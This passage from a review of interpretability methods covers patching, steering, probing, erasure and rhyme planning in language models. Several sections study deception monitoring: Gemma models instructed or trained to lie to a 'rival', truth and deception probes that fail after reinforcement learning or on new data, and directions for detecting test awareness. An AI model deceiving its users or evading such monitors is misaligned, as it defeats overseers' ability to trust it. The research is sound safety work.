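The original tracing result also depends on the method. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but hardly any peak when they swapped one subject for another. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers together, which typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are false, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping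 words gave the sharper peak. But the claim that facts are concentrated in a few layers now looks weaker than it did in 2022.

### When a part does more than the whole

Since a network may represent a property by a direction rather than a whole activation, researchers also patch directions. They copy only the amount of the direction from the other run and leave the rest of the activation as it was. To find a suitable direction, they often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by training until patching it produces the desired output. (DAS belongs to the theory of causal abstraction, which a later section covers.)

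Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a single direction in an activation can go wrong. For example, an activation might have two numbers, of which later layers read only the second. It is (6, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted one. Copying the whole clean activation into the corrupted run has no effect, because the second number is 0 in both. But a researcher might patch only the direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights both numbers equally. The clean activation has a component of about 4.2 along this direction and the corrupted one has none, so the patch adds 4.2 times the direction and turns (0, 0) into (3, 3). The output changes because the second number is now 3.

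The patch used the first number, which differs between the prompts but affects nothing, to change the second, which can affect the output but normally stays constant. Makelov and colleagues call the second direction dormant. This is the same mistake as driving B in the five-part circuit, and patching a whole part avoids it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied GPT-2 small on the task of predicting which of two names completes a sentence. DAS produced a direction in an MLP block that seemed to carry the positions of the two names, although the block contributes very little to the task. They expect such misleading directions to be common in MLP blocks because many directions in a block's neuron activity have no effect on its output. They consider patching safer in the residual stream, where they found a direction for the same information that passed further tests.

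The illusion could also explain why edits work in layers that do not store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of small weight edit that ROME makes, so an edit could activate a dormant path in such a layer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had mentioned another description of the same arithmetic, in which two directions both carry the information, their effects cancel, and the patch separates these two real influences, but they thought it implausible that so many MLP blocks would contain pairs that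 cancel perfectly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made the dispute easier to test by comparing each trained direction with a patch of the whole activation. They proved that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, as long as the output responds roughly linearly. In the example, patching (0.71, 0.71) raises the second number by 3 and patching the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71) lowers it by 3. These add up to 0, which is the effect of patching the whole activation. So a direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation moves the output the opposite way.

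Patching in a trained direction often changes a model's output more than replacing the whole activation does. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction that switched the verdict on a film review, and patched it into the last state before the output. This moved the verdict three times as far as replacing the whole state, which at that point has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Inside the network, trained directions had a larger effect than the whole activation at most of the places tested, including some where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect.

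The usual training objective keeps rewarding a direction for making the desired answer more probable, so it favours directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally cancel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole prompt, most of the excess effect disappeared. Wu and colleagues seem to have been right that training was a large part of the problem, but the fault is in the standard way of training DAS as well as in one team's experiments. A large effect is not good evidence that a direction carries the concept, and researchers should always report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the direction's own effect.

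### Adding a vector

Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector.

Researchers often make the steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Steering resembles electrical stimulation more than patching does, because it adds to the existing activity at a strength the experimenter chooses. Suppose an activation has 2 units of some direction on negative reviews and 6 on positive ones. Patching in the value from a positive review always gives 6. Steering by 4 units raises a negative review's value from 2 to 6, but it also raises a positive review's from 6 to 10, which neither kind of review produces. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Mishra and others that steering takes activations outside the set that any prompt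 can reach.

Steering can change behaviour such as the sentiment of a text, but Liu also cites work on 36 models that found that its success varied widely. Even when steering clearly succeeds, the cause may not be the one the researcher had in mind. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models could tell what follows from a statement. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct correctly accepted that Bob is a friend of Alice if Alice is a friend of Bob. But it also accepted that Alice is married to herself if she is married to Bob, and it recognised none of 4,957 contradictions.

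Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes and added the resulting vector to the activations in a late layer. When they did this only on the kinds of problem that the model got wrong, accuracy rose to 100%. When they did it on problems that the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called valid conclusions contradictions.

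The vector had made the answer "contradiction" more likely regardless of the problem. The model's successes were all problems where the right answer was "entailment", and its failures were nearly all problems where it was "contradiction", so the comparison mixed up reasoning with the choice of label. Directly raising the score of "contradiction" had the same effect as the vector on other reasoning tests. The original benchmark could not have revealed this because every steered problem had the same right answer, so a model that always gave that answer would get them all right.

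### Readable but not steerable

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a variable that they could read from a model but not use to control it. People tend to take more risks after an open loss, such as a fall in the value of shares they still own, than after a loss they have settled by selling. They gave the model Gemma 3 4B pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was open or settled, and used 756 pairs to find a direction for this difference at layer 18. In another 756 pairs, the settled prompt's activations were further along this direction 91% of the time.

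They then steered along the direction on 648 prompts that asked for a bet or investment of up to 1,000 francs and a level of risk. The median change was zero for both the amount and the risk level at every strength. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but steering towards "open" also raised it, by 12 francs, when it should have lowered it if the direction controlled the choice. Steering along a similar direction slightly changed how often the model labelled a scenario as settled, from 14.0% to 19.8% when steered one way and to 12.0% when steered the other, though some of those prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice.

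The direction may track how the prompts describe an outcome without affecting the choice of a number. But Walsh and Barkett steered at only one layer and one token position, so the choice might depend on the information elsewhere. Gemma's choices may also hardly depend on whether a loss is settled. Their test of ordinary behaviour pooled 25 models, and in Gemma the strength of the direction did not predict differences in bets within a pair. Patching the whole state from one prompt to its partner would help narrow down the explanation. If that also left the bets unchanged, there would be no effect at that location for a single direction to reproduce.

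Liu found a similar gap with medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes reasoned at length and then gave a wrong answer to a question it usually got right. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind, so the information was only weakly readable. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved its accuracy.

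The vector for these failures mostly overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers. Steering along this shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Erasing the failure direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did not. The failure signal seems to share its direction with information the model needs to answer the questions, so a fixed vector cannot change one without disturbing the other.

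## Probing in neural networks

Walsh and Barkett could tell from Gemma's activations whether a loss was open or settled, but steering the model along the direction that separated the two barely changed its bets. Researchers usually read such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Building a linear probe for whether a sentence is in the past tense takes four steps.

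1. She runs the network on many sentences and stores the activation h from one layer, often at the last token.
2. She labels each activation 1 if the sentence is in the past tense and 0 if it is not.
3. On part of the data, she fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b tends to be positive for label 1 and negative for label 0.
4. She tests the probe on sentences that she kept out of the fitting.

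The product w·h is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. With w = (2, −1) and b = −3, the activation (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so the probe classifies it as "past". The activation (1, 2) scores −3, so the probe classifies it as "not past". The weights also define a direction in activation space, which the researcher can later delete or steer along.

Many studies report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of its accuracy. Like choice probability, AUROC compares the probe's score for every example labelled 1 with its score for every example labelled 0. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse.

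Like a recording electrode, a probe leaves the system undisturbed, and a successful reading doesn't show that the system uses the information. Unlike an electrode, a probe is trained on labelled examples of the property it is meant to find. It may therefore learn to work out the answer itself from whatever the activations contain, as a powerful enough classifier could recognize faces from the activity of a retina.

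### Two early warnings

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, so that "dog", for example, might always be a preposition. ELMo has no reason to represent these random tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

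selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could memorize nearly any labels. Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0).

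*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the random tags because the control task gives a word like "love" one tag everywhere, though in English it can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore rewards pure memorizing in a way that real language doesn't. Researchers still use control tasks, but some now design them around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would work. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

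A selective probe can still find information that the network doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them. In one type of network, a probe could still identify the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% in networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

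Much of this information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained earlier on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 64%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data. They also trained a network to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Such information is like part C in the invented five-part circuit, the copy that no other part reads.

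### Deleting what the probe found

An obvious next step is to combine the recording with a lesion, by deleting the information that the probe reads and watching what the network does. If w has length 1, the researcher can delete its direction from an activation with

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

Suppose the direction is w = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is h = (5, 0). The activation contains 5 × 0.6 = 3 units of the direction, and removing them gives h′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The result contains 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0 units of the direction, and the part of h perpendicular to w is unchanged.

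In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this projection repeatedly. They fitted a probe, deleted the directions it used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had the language model BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

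BERT normally predicted 94% of the words correctly. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information reduced this to 12.3%, while deleting random directions reduced it to 56.5%. Deleting information about where phrases begin did not lower BERT's accuracy, although a probe could read that information with 85.1% accuracy (always guessing the more common label would give 59.3%). Across six properties, the probe's accuracy was not clearly related to the damage from deleting the property, although six is a small sample.

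The procedure can destroy much more than its target. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and needed up to 779 projections, although BERT's activations contain only 768 numbers. The paper compared this with mean projection, which uses the average activations to find and delete one direction per label. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each deletion, with the accuracy after deleting an equal number of random directions in brackets.

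| Property deleted | Repeated projection | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |

In the first two rows, repeated projection did less damage than deleting random directions, so those results give no evidence that BERT used the property. Mean projection did far more damage than its random control in all three rows. After it, new probes could detect little of the property, doing at best slightly better than guessing the most common label. So BERT seems to use these properties to predict words, but most of the damage from repeatedly deleting the detailed tags came from losing other information.

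### Refitting the probe

Many researchers delete only the one direction that their probe found. They take a large fall in performance as evidence that the network needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still there after the deletion.

Suppose an activation contains the same value twice, h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number, so w = (1, 0). Projecting out w gives h′ = (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second number. If the later layers use only the first number, the network fails at its task although y is still available. If they use only the second, its performance doesn't change, even though the task depends entirely on y.

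Jiang tested this on small networks with four layers and 128 numbers per activation. They were transformers and several kinds of network that carry a running state from token to token, including Mamba. The networks learned to track the parity of a string of bits (whether it has had an odd or even number of 1s so far), the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, or how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of its starting accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced task accuracy by close to a third but did not reduce the refitted probe's accuracy. On the other two tasks, it reduced task accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest the networks did not use what the probe had read.

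Jiang then deleted directions one after another, as Elazar and colleagues had done, until no linear probe beat chance or the number of directions reached a fixed limit. The measure of damage was

loss = (intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − chance).

If a network falls from 100% to 75% on a task where guessing gives 50%, the loss is 0.5. The table shows the average loss for some of the networks.

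| Task and network | Directions deleted | Loss from readable directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | about 96 of 128 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Rearrangements, small transformer | about 96 of 128 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Parity, pretrained Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity, pretrained Mamba-130M | 256 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

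Networks that barely changed after losing one direction lost most of their ability after losing the whole readable subspace. Deleting random subspaces of the same size did little harm. The bracket result stops at 32 directions because deleting 100 random directions also badly hurt performance on that task.

This is good evidence that deleting one direction is a poor test of whether a network needs a property, but weaker evidence about how networks normally use what probes read. On parity and rearrangements, Jiang mostly erased information at the small networks' last layer, and the erased property was the answer the network had to give, so a large loss is not very surprising. The bracket result for the small transformer is more informative because Jiang erased information in its first layer. The random subspaces may also have carried less of the variation in the activations than the readable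 ones, although they were the same size.

All of the networks were small, and the pretrained ones had received further training on these artificial tasks. In the pretrained networks, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit, so the erasure was usually incomplete. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one small Mamba network, deleting 23 directions left a new probe at chance on parity, yet the network still solved the task, possibly by using the information in a nonlinear form.

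Jiang also found that the layer where a probe reads a property most accurately is not always the layer where deleting that property does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by about 30 percentage points. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy could therefore intervene at the wrong one.

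### Taking a truth probe apart

Whether a network uses a probe's direction and why the direction matters are separate questions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They broke the probe's direction into smaller pieces using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 16,384.

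They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then again by the slope of the model's answer with respect to each feature, much as attribution patching does. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

The team then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False". They also measured how much each ablation changed the probe's score.

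| Features ablated | Answers switched | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Steepest effect on the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score on real statements | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed its score much more than removing the features high in both rankings, but switched only half as many answers. Removing a feature makes little difference if it is rarely active, even if it points in the probe's direction. The selection in the fourth row also took account of how active each feature was, and removing those features switched the most answers of any set.

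This result is less damaging to probes than the paper's title suggests. The team did use the probe's score to find features that affect the answer, once they considered more than the probe's weights. Deleting the probe's whole direction also switched 18.1% of answers, so the direction influences behaviour. By Jiang's argument, however, 18.1% doesn't measure how much the answers depend on truth, because a refitted probe might still read truth from what remains after the deletion.

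Ablating the features also did not switch the model from lying to honesty. In one test with 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one task, and the features come from an approximation of the activations.

### When two labels agree

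A probe is named after the labels it was trained on, but another property may have matched those labels on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can make a truth probe fail. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. If a researcher trains a probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies, the true bit always equals the answer the model should give, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe has learned.

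With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true bit therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, because swapping the labels reverses every comparison. So a score far below chance doesn't show that information about the true bit has disappeared from the activations.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to the rival on every test trial. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed from trial to trial, so a probe could not succeed by reading which letter the model was about to produce. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with the rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test activations, so the first probe's low score is not evidence that the model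 had learned to hide what it knew.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt rather than anything like a belief. The reversal didn't happen in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In those models, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969.

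Refitting a probe for each condition can cause a similar confusion. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each version's conversations with allies scored from 0.080 to 1.000 when tested on rivals, but a single probe trained on another version scored from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent difference between versions came from the probes. On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had been perfect on new conversations with allies.

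The conclusion of a probing study can depend on how the training prompts are worded. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers usually find such a direction by taking the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, kept the tasks identical, and tried all 36 pairings. Across four Qwen2.5 models, 21 pairings suggested that larger models detect tests better, and 15 suggested the opposite.

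The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For different pairs of prompts, the similarity was only 0.37. Averaging over many wordings would help with this dependence on the prompts, but adding more test questions would hardly help.

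### What a probe is good for

Probes can help locate where a network computes something. In another version of Jayabahu's game, Gemma had to work out the secret bit by comparing two quantities. By layer 4, a probe could read a bit given in the prompt, but probe accuracy on the bit that Gemma had to work out stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers. This suggests that Gemma computed the bit between layer 16 and the layer where accuracy became perfect, by the same reasoning as for illusory contours in the visual areas. A failure to read a property can also be informative, but a linear probe may miss a property that the network represents nonlinearly.

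Prediction may be enough if the researcher only wants a monitor, such as one that flags answers likely to be false. Such a monitor can work whether or not the signal causes the error, as long as the two keep occurring together. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish right from wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. The AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 language models. On these questions, the probes did much better than methods based on the models' output probabilities, but on ordinary questions they did about as well. The models were reading answers that the researchers supplied, so monitoring text that a model writes freely might be harder.

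Cho and colleagues also found that erasing the probe's subspace reduced detection to chance. This shows only that the detector depends on the subspace, though they took it as evidence that the subspace is necessary. To show that the model depends on it too, they would have to erase it and measure the model's answers. They did test behaviour in their steering experiments, which changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in one model.

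The relationship may not hold in new situations, which is a larger problem for a monitor. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, the AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several sets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Jayabahu cites deception probes that scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new kinds of deception. Further training of the model can also break a monitor. In other work Jayabahu cites, the average score outside the training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning.

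A monitor's reading is also a poor measure of whether someone has fixed the problem it detects. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied speech recognizers that make more errors for some groups of speakers. In one recognizer that made fewer errors for women than for men, they steered the activations for male speakers towards those for female speakers. A probe at the next layer then classified 99.9% of the men's recordings as female, up from 8.1%, but the word error rate also rose slightly, from 36.8% to 36.9%.

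Jayabahu recommends training truth probes on both honest and deceptive conversations. This requires examples already labelled as deceptive, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

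## Rhyme planning in language models studied with all three methods

Researchers can sometimes use a probe to decode a word that a model has not written yet, but this alone does not show that the model planned the word. Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the last word of the second line has a known position and has to rhyme. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have selected a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or it could have selected "rabbit" before writing "His" and then written a line that leads to that word.

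### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used a separately trained network to break the model's activity on this couplet into features, then worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it. An important group was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the rhyme.

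The team then changed these features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, the model tended to end the line with "green" although it doesn't rhyme. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, making the same changes at any other token had no effect.

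The interventions also changed the words before the rhyme. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features active before comparisons such as "like a", and suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison. In another poem, an intervention changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is unusually complete evidence, because the team read the planned word, suppressed it and injected another one, all at the same position. However, they suppressed features by steering them negatively, which can do more than remove them. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that the evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outside researchers cannot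 repeat the experiments.

### Fourteen open models

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used simpler methods on 14 models that anyone can download. They came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Each model completed 1,200 couplets. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 of the completions to predict the rhyme word from the model's state at a single token, and tested the probes on the other 200.

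The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each token is. They did far better at the line break of a couplet, so the models do not always carry this much information about later words.

Ma and Rui also compared probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the second line. If the model prepares the rhyme at the line break, a probe should read the rhyme better there. In Gemma-3, the line break's largest advantage at any layer grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion parameters showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did. Judging by the probes alone, the largest models in all three families seem to prepare the rhyme at the line break.

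Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different rhymes, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Each prompt included the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Ma and Rui copied the model's state at one token from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and let the model finish the line. The patch succeeded if the new line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the patch succeeded in some of the models when every layer was patched at once. Each figure is based on 100 completions.

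| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break produced the other rhyme at most 7% of the time in 13 of the 14 models, all except Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui patched that model's layers one at a time, patching the last word had a strong effect in the early layers but lost it around layer 30. Patching the line break began to have an effect at about the same depth, and its success rate peaked at 63% in layer 33. The sample was small, with five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. But steering with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

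Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them attend almost entirely to the last word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. When they patched all five with only the information that came from the last word, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, 90% as often as when they replaced the whole state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

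### An unread copy at the line break

A probe can read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but patching that position has no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply attend to the last word and pick up information about its sound, which no later step uses from that position. The line break would then be like C in the five-part circuit, and the model would get the rhyme from the last word itself.

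This is the most natural explanation, but the patching results also fit another. A patch at the line break leaves the original last word in place. If later tokens can get the rhyme from either position, and the last word takes precedence when the two conflict, the patch will not change the rhyme even though the model sometimes uses the line break. To separate these explanations, a researcher could block attention to the last word and see whether the line break is then enough for the model to rhyme.

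When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to both the last word and the line break, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed well, although the words leading up to the rhyme fitted it best with both available. The line break is therefore not necessary, even in the model where patching it works. It seems to resemble A, which carries the signal but has a backup. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B gets the rhyme from the line break in an ordinary run, or only responds when someone patches in a different rhyme there. The last word loses its influence after layer 30, so later layers must get the rhyme from somewhere else, which favours the first possibility.

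### Working backwards from the rhyme

Ma and Rui's patching experiment measured only whether the line ended in the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is only half of planning. They require a representation of a future word or concept to meet two conditions:

- It causes the model to produce that word or concept later (forward planning).
- It causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it (backward planning).

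Their example for the second condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin does not affect the word in between.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested a case where a model prepares for a noun with a single word, the article. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must choose "an" before it writes the noun. Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Features for the coming noun were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. These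 effects mostly disappeared when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the noun features must act through later features that select the article. These results meet both conditions, although the model plans only one word ahead.

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of a plan when the larger Qwen3 models begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial, since the largest model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering.

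Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but these changes did not clearly make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each steered line and from the corresponding original line, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning.

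Maar and colleagues studied 23 models, including some of the same Qwen3 models, and reached the opposite conclusion. They steered each model from one rhyme sound towards another at a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma2 9B originally continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

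To test whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, they took second lines such as this one, deleted the last word, and had the model supply it again without seeing the first line. If the rhyme had affected only the last word, the model should now produce it only at the chance rate. All of the models produced it more often than that. After steering, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering.

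The two tests differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so steering was already pushing the model toward the new rhyme, and better preparation might have added little. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them. The test by Maar and colleagues is more sensitive because it removes the pressure to rhyme. But first lines that end in "night" may lead to second lines about stars, which may end in "light" without any plan. This is less likely with the steered lines, because the first line was written for a different rhyme, though the steering vector might carry some of the topic.

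How far ahead the models prepare is also unclear. In all 23 models, steering worked at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. But a vector added there may simply make the rest of the network process one word as if it were another, which would also affect a model that retrieved the rhyme only near the end of the second line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui for the models they both tested. Even in Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that did most to carry the rhyme into the second line usually affected word choice only towards the end of that line.

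A model could therefore attend to the first line as it writes, so that the rhyme sound influences the last few words without the model choosing a particular word in advance. This would fit both sets of results for Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that plan over such short distances, for instance by promoting "in the night" before the model writes "night". But when they steered with these kinds of features in simple stories, only about 10% of the largest model's outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had a suitable phrase leading up to it.

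### Looking ahead in stories

Stories give a model fewer clues about where a future word will appear. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. Earlier work had treated the ability to predict the animal from the model's state at the prompt's last token as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen's probes could do this well in some models, including Llama-3 8B. But when they replaced that state in every layer with the one from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to the second animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal did not change.

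The information might still affect the choice through other tokens. But the sentences also showed little preparation. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would fit many other animals.

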